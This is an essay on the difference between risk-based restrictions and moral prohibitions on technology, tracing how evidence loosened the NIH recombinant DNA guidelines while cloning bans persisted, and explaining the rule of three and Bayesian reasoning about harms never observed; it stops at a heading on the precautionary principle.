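# Risk-Based and Moral Restrictions on Technology, and How Evidence Affects Their Survival

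## Two kinds of restriction and how to tell them apart

Governments, research funders and professional bodies sometimes limit what people may do with a technology, for example by forbidding an experiment or allowing it only in a special laboratory. Broadly, they argue either that the act is dangerous, perhaps because a new organism might make people ill, or that it would be wrong even if it harmed nobody. The difference may affect how long a restriction lasts, because people can investigate a danger and find it smaller than they feared. Both arguments have come up in disputes over DNA research, modified crops and human reproduction, and more recently over artificial intelligence.

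The usual example of a restriction based on danger is the one on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different sources, typically by putting a gene from one species into a bacterium. Early in the 1970s, some of the scientists doing this work worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into an infectious one. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines that bound the researchers it funded, and it later loosened them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes a general revision in December 1978, lower containment requirements in January and November 1980, and a July 1981 exemption for work with the laboratory bacterium used in about 80 percent of studies. Another revision followed in April 1982, less than six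 years after the first version. The guidelines remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and some experiments still needed approval in advance.

Bans on cloning people have lasted much longer. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. California banned human reproductive cloning the same year. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organization, opened a treaty against it for signature, the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998). The treaty took effect in 2001 and has no expiry date. None of the US federal cloning bills that came after Dolly became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

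A *risk-based restriction* is a limit on a technology that its supporters justify by a harm the technology might cause, and that is open to revision if the harm proves unlikely or manageable. A *moral prohibition*, or taboo, is a limit that its supporters justify by the belief that the act is wrong in itself, whatever its risks and benefits. Ethicists draw a similar distinction between extrinsic objections, which concern consequences, and intrinsic ones, which concern the act or process. In *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, Comstock finds no justifiable basis for the intrinsic objections to modified crops and some merit in the extrinsic ones, though not enough to give up the crops.

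### The lifting condition

A restriction's *lifting condition* is the finding or event that is supposed to end it. Sometimes the people who propose a restriction write one down. Before the NIH guidelines existed, a committee of scientists under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments. According to the terms quoted in Talbot (1983), *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the pause was to last "until the potential hazards of such recombinant DNA molecules have been better evaluated", or until there were adequate methods to keep the molecules from spreading.

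The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997), in *Recommendations of the Commission*, took a similar position on cloning. It asked Congress to forbid any attempt to clone a child because it considered the technique "not safe to use in humans at this time". It also asked for a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. The commission suggested three to five years, with an expert report on the science and the ethics before then, and left open whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently. A sunset clause is weaker than a lifting condition because it makes lawmakers reconsider the ban by a fixed date but doesn't specify what results would justify lifting it.

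Most restrictions have neither. For those, one can ask supporters what finding would lead them to lift the restriction. There are three possible answers.

| What would lead supporters to lift the restriction? | Example |
|---|---|
| A finding that researchers can obtain | Recombinant DNA rules: evidence that the standard laboratory bacterium stays harmless when it carries foreign DNA |
| A finding that nobody can obtain safely | Cloning a child, for those who fear for the child's health and do not accept animal results as proof: the direct test is to produce cloned children |
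| None | Cloning a child, for those who hold that it violates human dignity |

Cloning appears twice because its opponents give different answers. The case for the middle row comes from the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). In experiments on six mammal species, more than 89 percent of the cloned embryos transferred to females never came to birth, and many of the animals born alive were abnormal or became so. The council thought it a mistake to assume that better techniques would soon make the risk acceptable. It argued that even a high success rate in animals would not be enough, because species had responded very differently to identical methods. Researchers therefore could not use animal results to determine how large the risk to the first human clones would be, and those children could not consent to it. The council concluded that there was "no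 ethical way to try to discover" whether cloning could become safe.

Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who sat on California's cloning committee, knew the same animal data but asked for less proof. In *Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely*, Greely (2002) told the Senate that the procedure should prove about as safe in other mammals, preferably primates, as ordinary reproduction or in vitro fertilization (IVF) before anyone seriously considered allowing it. That standard is demanding, but researchers could in principle meet it without using human embryos. So the same fear can belong in the first row or the second, depending on how much proof people want.

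Another weakness of the middle answer is that somebody may run the forbidden test. The President's Council conceded that critics had once said of IVF, too, that even trying to find out whether it was safe would be an unethical experiment. Doctors went ahead, the procedure became common, and the old argument now strikes many people as irrelevant. The council replied that cloning is biologically different, since IVF sets off a process of development that evolution has shaped, while cloning requires an unnatural reprogramming of the donor's DNA. The council may well be right about the odds of success, but a restriction of this sort can still end if one person ignores it and the result is a healthy child.

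The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection* (1998) is an example of the last row. It rests the ban on human cloning "first and foremost on human dignity", which cloning endangers by making a person an instrument of somebody else's purposes. It adds that even a future case in which nobody is treated as an instrument would not sufficiently justify cloning. Experimental results are therefore not supposed to change a government's mind about the ban. Signatory states may not suspend it in an emergency, though any of them can leave the treaty on about three months' notice.

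Even here the reasons are mixed. The treaty's preamble also mentions medical, psychological and social difficulties, and the drafters argue that natural genetic recombination probably leaves a person freer than a genome someone else has chosen. Evidence could bear on all of these points, but the argument from dignity would remain even if all the evidence favored cloning.

### Reason, motive and what keeps a rule in force

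The lifting-condition test can give different results for the same rule, depending on whether it is applied to the rule's stated reason, its supporters' motives, or whatever keeps it in force.

California shows how the first two can differ. The state's 1997 ban was due to expire after five years, and the law required a committee to advise on what to do next. Greely reports that all twelve members thought the danger to the children's health was enough to compel a ban. A large majority also thought that other considerations would justify a ban "even if it were proven safe", though they could not agree on which ones. According to California Healthline's *Panel Recommends Legislation Banning Reproductive Cloning But Allowing Therapeutic Cloning*, the panel advised the state to replace the temporary ban with a permanent one. Because the safety problem might be solved, a permanent ban fits the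 majority's view better than it fits the safety concern that all the members shared.

Greely said the safety worries were "not a smoke-screen", and the record of animal cloning supports him: miscarriages, stillbirths, birth defects at ten times the normal rate, and almost no success with primates. People can sincerely hold a reason that would be enough by itself and also have a second, underlying one. The second becomes visible only when the first no longer applies, or when someone asks them to imagine that it doesn't.

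A committee member who would ban cloning "even if proven safe" may also be worried about harms other than bodily ones. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission listed worries that a cloned child might have a weaker sense of individuality, and that the quality of parenting might suffer. These are still predictions of harm, so a ban defended on such grounds is a risk-based restriction. To find out whether someone holds a moral prohibition, one has to keep removing feared harms until either the objection goes or there are no harms left. The President's Council was explicit that its own objections would remain, writing that a person can suffer an injustice "quite apart from any experienced harm". In *To Clone or Not to Clone*, an essay for the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, the council's executive director likewise praised its report for making a case that did not depend on the current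 state of the technology.

People who argue about risk can also have unstated moral motives. Researchers at The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, suggest that some objections to modified organisms "couched as concerns about risks" may contain moral views about nature. They also quote a California Fish and Game commissioner who openly called the GloFish, an aquarium fish that glows because of an added gene, "a question of values, not a question of science". Someone who feels that way but argues in public about effects on rivers will probably not be satisfied by a good study of those effects.

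A rule's survival may not depend on its stated reason or its supporters' motives. In a well-known theory, the economist Bruce Yandle argues that regulation lasts when two kinds of group want it, one that justifies it publicly and one that profits from it and quietly helps it politically. He named the theory after the supporters of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers backed them because they sold more when the legal shops were shut. If Yandle is right, refuting the justification may not be enough to end a rule, since some supporters profit from it whether or not the justification is true.

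Procedure also matters. Johnson writes that by 1978 the original recombinant DNA guidelines were clearly stricter than necessary and clearly needed a built-in process for revision. The 1978 version let anyone propose a revision and required an advisory committee to consider it in public. Talbot counts a revision about every three months from then until August 1982. But a practice can stay off limits even when there is very little law against it. Greely thought that condemnation by professional bodies, the threat of lawsuits and doctors' own duty to do no harm would stop all but the most reckless from cloning a child, whether or not a legislature acted.

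### Predictions and norms

The lifting-condition test borrows from the philosophy of science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper (1902–1994) proposed falsifiability to separate scientific theories from metaphysical and mythological claims. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The reference article *Falsifiability* gives the simple logical version. If a hypothesis H implies a checkable prediction O, and O turns out true, H has passed one test but may fail the next. If O turns out false, H must be false. For example, Newton's theory of gravity implied that Mercury's orbit would rotate slowly at a certain rate, but astronomers measured a different rate.

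A restriction can be risk-based and still have no usable lifting condition, because its supporters have never said which harm they expect or how likely they think it is. A single dangerous specimen would refute the claim "This laboratory bacterium cannot become dangerous by taking up foreign DNA," but no experiment or number of years without harm could refute "Something terrible may come of this research one day." Supporters who rely on the second kind of claim may answer "none" to the test because their claim is vague, even if they have no moral objection.

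A moral rule is unfalsifiable for a different reason, which is that it does not predict anything. "Do not enslave people" is an instruction, and no observation could show it to be false. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) distinguished two things that are both called laws. A law of nature describes a regularity, so one genuine exception refutes it, whereas a norm tells people what to do and is not refuted when they break it. Using slavery as an example, he argued that the decision to oppose it does not depend on any fact about how people are born, and that if people were born in chains, many of us might still demand that the chains be removed.

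Popper did not think this made moral rules arbitrary. He pointed out that people also invent mathematical systems and symphonies, and nobody infers that one symphony is as good as another. One can criticize a norm by comparing it with other standards or by working out what it would require. Facts also limit which norms are workable. People cannot keep working harder while eating less, whatever rule they adopt. But in Popper's account, facts alone cannot settle which of the workable rules to adopt. He acknowledged that many thinkers disagree and hold that some norms follow from human nature. On either view, it would be a mistake to treat "no evidence would change my mind" as proof of a bad reason. Saying so is a serious fault in someone making a claim about the safety of bacteria, but most people would want someone opposed to slavery to say it.

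### A simple thesis and two ways it could fail

This suggests that evidence ends risk-based restrictions but not moral prohibitions. The thesis is only worth testing if one classifies the restrictions before checking which survived. Anyone who labels every rule that fell "risk-based" and every survivor "moral" makes the thesis true by definition.

First, it could fail for risk-based restrictions. People may keep such a restriction after good evidence has come in because they profit from it or find it too much trouble to change. They may also drop one for reasons mostly unrelated to evidence, such as commercial pressure or the fear of falling behind a rival. A rule that ended soon after reassuring data appeared did not necessarily end because of the data, and critics have raised this doubt about the rules on recombinant DNA.

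The other possible failure is that moral prohibitions also give way, even if no one refutes them, because people get used to the practice. IVF may be an example. It was an ordinary medical procedure by 2002, though the President's Council still maintained that the first attempts may have been unethical experiments on the unborn, despite their fortunate results. Nothing that happened in the clinics had disproved the principle behind this objection.

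## How evidence loosened the recombinant DNA rules

Recombinant DNA research is the usual example of evidence ending risk-based restrictions, since NIH relaxed its rules as the danger came to look small. That account is mostly accurate, but some of the evidence predated the rules, and Congress and industry were also pressuring the scientists at the time.

The technique depends on restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences. Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, writes in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that a doctoral student in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI in spring 1972. Researchers at Stanford found that it leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA it has cut can join, whatever species they came from. A researcher can open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another), insert a foreign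 gene, and put the ring back into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides. The usual host was K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* taken from a Stanford Hospital patient in the 1920s and kept in laboratories ever since.

### The feared harm and the pause

In 1971, Paul Berg's group at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumor cells. The group also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in human intestines, so bacteria carrying tumor-virus genes might escape, colonize people, spread from person to person and perhaps cause cancer.

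Berg consulted other scientists, and that fall he postponed the step involving bacteria. A virologist at NIH remembered Berg telling him that some of these scientists saw a line in manipulating the genome that nobody should cross until they knew more. They expected to cross it eventually, although the word "line" suggests a taboo.

Scientists already had some reassuring evidence about SV40. Manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and some batches contained the virus. In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to discuss the hazards of tumor viruses. They heard that the several million people who had received contaminated vaccine showed no apparent change in cancer rates, though only a fuller study could make anyone confident. In any case, the vaccine record could not show what the viral DNA would do inside a gut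 bacterium.

EcoRI made joining DNA easy, which made the question more urgent. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that each carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and those still present on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study. The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote a letter on their behalf, which *Science* published that September. It warned of new hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

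The academy turned to Berg, whose committee met for a single day in April 1974 and published its call for a pause that July. It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
- joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA

The committee also asked researchers to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, asked NIH to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but scientists everywhere observed it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

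### Asilomar and what it left out

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975. About 150 molecular biologists attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists. Working groups tried to rank experiments by danger, but they had very little evidence to use. Fredrickson points out that evidence of the danger would eventually have to come from the experiments they were restricting.

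Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted a partial solution called biological containment. Scientists would weaken the bacteria, viruses or plasmids they used so that these could not survive outside the laboratory. Research could then continue before anyone knew how dangerous it was, because an escaped organism would die.

On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's proposition that "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people opposed the organizers' full statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause seven months earlier. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

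The organizers had kept the genetic engineering of human beings and weapons off the agenda, though one working group still wrote a warning about military uses and recommended a treaty against them. The meeting focused on questions such as whether K-12 could survive in the gut, whether its plasmids would spread to other bacteria, and whether an animal gene would work inside a bacterium. These questions were hard in 1975, but experiments could answer them. Nothing at Asilomar addressed the objection that redesigning human beings is wrong, and no later finding about bacteria could have answered it.

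Berg and David Baltimore, another of the organizers, both said that the conference's success depended greatly on keeping to scientific issues. They don't think the format suits disputes such as the one over stem cells, and Grace reports that an attempt to use it for stem cells apparently failed because that controversy was not about science. Recombinant DNA is therefore a somewhat biased test of whether evidence can end a restriction, because the organizers had set aside in advance the objections that evidence was least likely to weaken. One of these objections returned decades later over germline editing, which changes DNA that descendants will inherit.

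Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, argued in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. The historian Susan Wright makes a related criticism in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that Asilomar set the pattern for later policy by treating the whole matter as technical and putting biomedical researchers at the center of the decisions.

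### The 1976 guidelines

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned Asilomar's idea of matching safeguards to estimated danger into a detailed code. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which meant ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, sealed cabinets and the other equipment of a laboratory for the deadliest germs. They also set three levels of biological containment for work with *E. coli*. EK1 was standard K-12, EK2 was a weakened strain of which no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals. Researchers needed higher levels of containment for more worrying DNA, and the guidelines forbade a few kinds of experiment altogether.

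These levels were largely guesses. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers had believed, so the rules would have given less protection than intended if the hazard had been real.

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. Researchers had to get NIH's approval for every change to a project, and NIH had promised frequent revisions but set no procedure for making them. The rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

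### The evidence that arrived, and how new it was

Participants at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, discussed the central fear, that foreign DNA might turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Specialists in intestinal infections explained why this was improbable. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, establish itself among the bacteria already in the intestine, harm its host and spread to new hosts. These abilities depend on many genes, and K-12 had lost several of them during its decades in the laboratory. One inserted piece of DNA was very unlikely to restore them all.

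The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson in July that the participants agreed K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen in this way. Ten days after the letter's date, the *New York Times* ran an item headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The papers came out in a medical journal the following year. A second question was whether K-12 might pass foreign DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut. K-12's own weakness does not settle that question, since the hardier bacteria would do the spreading.

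Much of what the specialists said at Falmouth was already known. Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules should have consulted other disciplines and especially lacked "the counsel of experts on infections". *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes a 1975 interview in which Norman Zinder, a member of Berg's committee, said much the same. Most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. Some laboratories were still moving cultures by sucking them up a glass tube, with a cotton plug to protect the mouth.

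A few people at Asilomar had the relevant knowledge. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal epidemics, presented experiments with a colleague showing that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. He also asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. That group's report discussed how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it. The guidelines were stricter than necessary partly because the people who wrote them had not used existing evidence.

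In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells can edit out but bacteria cannot. So an animal gene copied straight into *E. coli* usually fails to make its protein. Scientists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, which Grace says they did not know at the time of Asilomar. If such combinations had been occurring in nature all along, the laboratory versions were less novel.

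The most direct test was an experiment by two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, that was close to Pollack's scenario but used mice instead of people. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give them tumors, because even a small amount of working virus would show up as an infection. They put polyoma DNA into K-12, gave the bacteria to mice and looked for signs that the virus had started to multiply.

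In May 1977 a plaintiff sued to block Rowe and Martin's study, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued separately to halt all recombinant DNA research. In March 1978 the court denied the plaintiff an injunction, finding that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences of such experiments. The suit had some logic, because if bacteria carrying a tumor virus are dangerous, then making them to find out is dangerous too. Rowe and Martin could reduce this danger by working under the strictest containment and with a mouse virus. If the suit had succeeded, the country would have kept a restriction based on ignorance and forbidden the experiment best suited to reducing that ignorance.

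The researchers published their main results in 1979. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some preparations containing two joined copies did cause infections when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. Scientists who favored relaxation found the results strongly reassuring, because putting the virus into bacteria had made it much less infectious. Critics stressed the infections that did occur and argued that gene splicing had given a virus a new way into an animal. Both readings fit the data, because the first compares the spliced DNA with the natural virus and the second compares it with an ordinary bacterium, which carries no tumor virus. The first comparison is the better guide to whether the work was more dangerous than existing virology research, but it cannot show that the added risk was zero, and the results concerned only one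 virus.

### How NIH relaxed the rules

The general revision of December 1978, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments that scientists now thought harmless and lowered the containment required for others. According to the National Library of Medicine's note to an excerpt from Fredrickson's diary, the official reason was a growing realization that putting foreign DNA into K-12 did not create the hazards scientists had feared. Fredrickson adds that the new procedure for changing the rules allowed for their "eventual elimination" once they were no longer needed.

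Johnson's briefing for Congress gives the later steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers using K-12 now notify only a local safety committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with additional host cells; more changes to notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts, after a letter from representatives of the local committees |
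| April 1982 | General revision; the rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The 1982 revision, the last step in a general loosening of the guidelines, could have gone much further by making them voluntary. In April 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, proposed a voluntary code with no penalties, though they would have kept the prohibitions on certain experiments. A working group under Susan Gottesman opposed making the rules voluntary. Baltimore then offered a compromise, which the advisory committee modified and published in December 1981. That version dropped the prohibitions and only admonished researchers against cloning toxin genes or giving organisms new drug resistance. Three days later Gottesman published an alternative that kept the rules mandatory and required advance review of certain experiments. The committee chose her version in February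 1982 by 17 votes to 3. In June it also declined to add a ban on using the technique for biological weapons, because it thought a 1972 treaty already covered such weapons.

The guidelines are still in force in 2026, and institutions that receive NIH money for this research must comply. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines*, researchers need approval from both NIH and a local committee before they clone genes for very potent toxins, or give a microbe drug resistance that it does not acquire naturally and that could make a treatment less effective. Work with disease-causing organisms needs the local committee's approval. Most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 is exempt, but not if the DNA comes from organisms in the two highest risk groups. Such exemptions are made for one class of experiments at a time, based on a finding that the experiments "do not present a significant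 risk to health or the environment", according to MTSU (2026), a summary from Middle Tennessee State University.

NIH has also tightened the rules. A 2024 amendment added requirements for organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards. The draft would cover natural germs and toxins as well as modified organisms, but only where the research carries a known or potential risk to human health. NIH's table of changes (2026) shows that modified plants would no longer be covered and that one or a few committee members could approve some low-risk work. Comments closed on October 19, and the old guidelines apply until NIH issues a final version. If NIH adopts the draft, the rules will depend less on whether research uses the technique that alarmed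 people in 1973 and more on whether a particular organism can harm people.

### How much of this was politics

Wright rejects the standard account in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*. She argues that the issue was settled through the influence of governments, corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public, "not through the resolution of technical problems." She thinks much scientific uncertainty remained throughout, so the evidence could not have determined any particular policy.

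The timing gives her some support. NIH's advisory committee began rewriting the guidelines in January 1977, five months before Falmouth. In February NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from proposed legislation, including some that set heavy penalties. Members of that Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, and scientists lobbied hard against them. The Falmouth participants therefore met when the profession badly wanted to hear that K-12 was safe. None of the bills reached a floor vote. Berg himself believes that the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms.

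Wright's comparison with Britain suggests that the rules depended partly on who sat on the advisory committee, and not only on evidence. British officials had access to much the same science, but their advisory group included trade union representatives for laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. The two became similar again after 1978, as governments worried about foreign competition.

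Scientists also had trouble judging the risks of their own work. Pollack told Grace that he would probably have explained away his worries if the experiments at risk had been his own, and Berg and Singer both noticed colleagues who thought other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe. Fredrickson also had a stake in the research, since he ran the agency that paid for most of it.

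But a claim can be true even if people have a motive to believe it. The claim about K-12 could have been proved wrong, and in 1991 Fredrickson wrote that none of the feared hazards had appeared. How much such a record can prove is a separate statistical question. Fredrickson thought it unfair to hold the record against the people at Asilomar, who could not have known it in advance.

A purely political explanation has two further difficulties. First, politics delayed the relaxation as well as helping it. Fredrickson had a proposed revision in September 1977, but hearings, environmental law and the demands of opponents held it up for more than a year. Second, the rules loosened most for K-12, where the evidence was best, and stayed strict for toxins, drug resistance and dangerous germs. If industry and ambitious scientists had got their way, the rules would be expected to loosen across the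 board. The committee could have made everything voluntary, and its 17 to 3 vote came when commercial enthusiasm was high.

Evidence probably largely determined which experiments became exempt, while political and commercial interests affected how fast this happened and whose expertise counted. Wright is probably right that reassuring data would have had less effect if nobody had wanted to use them. Her argument is less able to explain why the remaining restrictions apply to the experiments they do.

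### Grace's comparison with AI

Katja Grace studied Asilomar to see whether people had ever dealt successfully with a risk like the one some researchers feared from advanced AI. She found that in both cases the danger was new and hard to assess, a mistake might be too damaging to learn from, and most precautions would be of little use if the danger was not real. The main exception at Asilomar was better laboratory safety, which was worth having anyway.

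She also found two large differences. Many of the most respected molecular biologists led the effort on recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk in 2015. Asilomar also dealt with experiments that laboratories could already do, while most work on AI risk addressed dangers at least fifteen years away. Both contrasts describe AI in 2015, and the second is much less accurate now.

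Grace concludes that Asilomar did not avert a disaster, because the danger was close to nonexistent. She thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, but she is less sure that the participants would have stopped a large part of their own field because of a worrying suspicion. They wanted to continue their research and keep outside regulators away, and some believed that nobody should ever constrain science. The scientists paused for some months and relaxed their rules when the news was good, so the case doesn't show what they would have done if the mice had died.

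## What an absence of harm can show, and who has to show it

By 1991, fifteen years after NIH issued its guidelines, none of the hazards scientists had feared from recombinant DNA had appeared. How reassuring that is depends on how many chances the harm had to occur and whether anyone would have noticed it. Doctors face the same question about a complication they have not yet seen, and statisticians have given them a simple way to answer it.

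### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial carries the same unknown probability of harm, p, and that the trials don't affect one another. A trial could be an operation, a patient taking a drug or a year of work in one laboratory. The chance that one trial passes without harm is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a record this clean would have had only a 5 percent chance:

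(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no harm, one can be 95 percent confident that the harm rate is no more than about 3/n. The approximation is good for more than 30 trials, and even with 20 it gives an upper limit of 15 percent, close to the exact 14 percent.

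*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data still allowed a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. The limit is higher for a small series because it contains less information, so a high limit doesn't mean that the surgeons were more dangerous.

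Suppose a regulator wants to show that a certain type of laboratory causes a serious outbreak less than once in a million laboratory-years. That takes about 3 million laboratory-years without an outbreak, or 30,000 years for 100 laboratories. A thousand laboratories could establish the same rate in 3,000 years, but they would also have ten times as many chances to cause an outbreak each year. For the world as a whole, the rate that an outbreak-free period can rule out depends on its length in years, not on the number of laboratories. Fifty years without an outbreak anywhere is still consistent with a rate as high as about 6 percent a year, or one outbreak every 17 years.

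The calculation also assumes that people would have noticed the harm. A medical methods paper, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A cancer that takes twenty years to develop will not show up in a five-year record. Harm can also be hard to distinguish from similar cases with other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, was designed to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a population like this, so they added a comparison group. A laboratory microbe that slightly raised the rate of a common cancer would be very hard to detect without a similar comparison.

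### Prior beliefs and hidden thresholds

The rule of three uses only the number of clean trials, and people usually know more than that. With Bayesian statistics, they can start with a probability based on what they already know, called a prior, and revise it as results come in. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this for harms that have never occurred, partly because methods meant to assume nothing can give different answers. After 300 clean trials, one standard prior puts the chance of harm in the next trial at 1 in 302, and another puts it at 1 in 602.

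The Bayesian formula is simplest when the question is whether a hazard exists at all. Let q be the harm rate per trial if the hazard is real. Then, after n clean trials,

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − q)ⁿ

The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean record if the hazard is real divided by the chance of one if it is not. That second chance is 1. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a hazard is real (odds of 1 to 9) and then sees 300 laboratory-years without harm.

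| Harm rate if the hazard is real (q) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.049 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.970 | 9.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9997 | 10.0% |
| Zero until some threshold, not yet reached | 1 | 10% |

The absence of harm on record nearly rules out a hazard that would strike once in 100 laboratory-years, but it barely changes the probability that a rare hazard exists.

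The last row is different because more time would not help. Some harms might appear only beyond a certain point, perhaps when a microbe acquires a particular combination of genes or when a product covers a large enough area. Until somebody reaches that point, q is zero in every trial, whether or not the hazard is real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so any number of clean years would leave the regulator's estimate at 10 percent. The polio vaccine record on SV40 had a similar gap.

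Someone who fears a threshold can therefore accept every past result and, without contradiction, remain just as worried. But people can always imagine a threshold slightly beyond the existing record, so those who rely on one should have some independent reason to expect it. Otherwise their fear is too vague for any finding to refute.

The formula also helps explain how scientists could stop worrying about K-12 within a few years, long before anyone had accumulated 3 million laboratory-years. A well-designed experiment makes q large. If a microbe would infect half the mice that received it, 20 uninfected mice would lower the likelihood ratio to about one in a million. The NIH mouse tests had this advantage over simply waiting, though not all their results were negative. Knowledge of how gut infections work also helped, by lowering the prior.

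### Adding the stakes

A regulator also has to consider how bad the harm would be. Let B be the expected benefit of lifting a restriction, P the probability that lifting it causes a disaster, and L the loss if that happens. A risk-neutral regulator, who cares only about the average outcome, lifts the restriction when

B > P × L

If lifting a restriction would save 10 lives a year but risk a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, the regulator should lift it as long as the chance of the disaster is less than 1 in 100 each year. If the disaster would kill 10 million, the chance has to be below one in a million. About 300 years without a disaster could show that the annual chance is below 1 in 100, but showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million years. When the possible loss is very large, the absence of past disasters is almost useless by itself, and the case for lifting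 the restriction has to come from experiments or from an understanding of how the harm would occur. Experts can disagree widely about such small probabilities, as they do about the chance of a pandemic from a laboratory accident.

*The Role of Informative Priors* warns that using the rule-of-three ceiling as P, as a precaution, can backfire. Suppose an established treatment kills 5 percent of patients, and 30 patients have had a new one without any deaths. The ceiling for the new treatment is about 10 percent, so a regulator who compared the two figures would keep the old treatment even if all the other evidence suggested that the new one was safer. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such ceilings also compounds the pessimism.

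This comparison doesn't apply to moral prohibitions, because an objection based on human dignity doesn't depend on P or B.

Some risk-based arguments work the same way in practice. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below a certain floor. No finite amount of evidence can reduce a probability to zero. Treating L as infinite has the same effect, because any P above zero then makes the expected loss greater than any finite benefit. People who reason this way are worried about consequences, but they have set a condition for lifting the restriction that nobody can meet.

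### The precautionary principle

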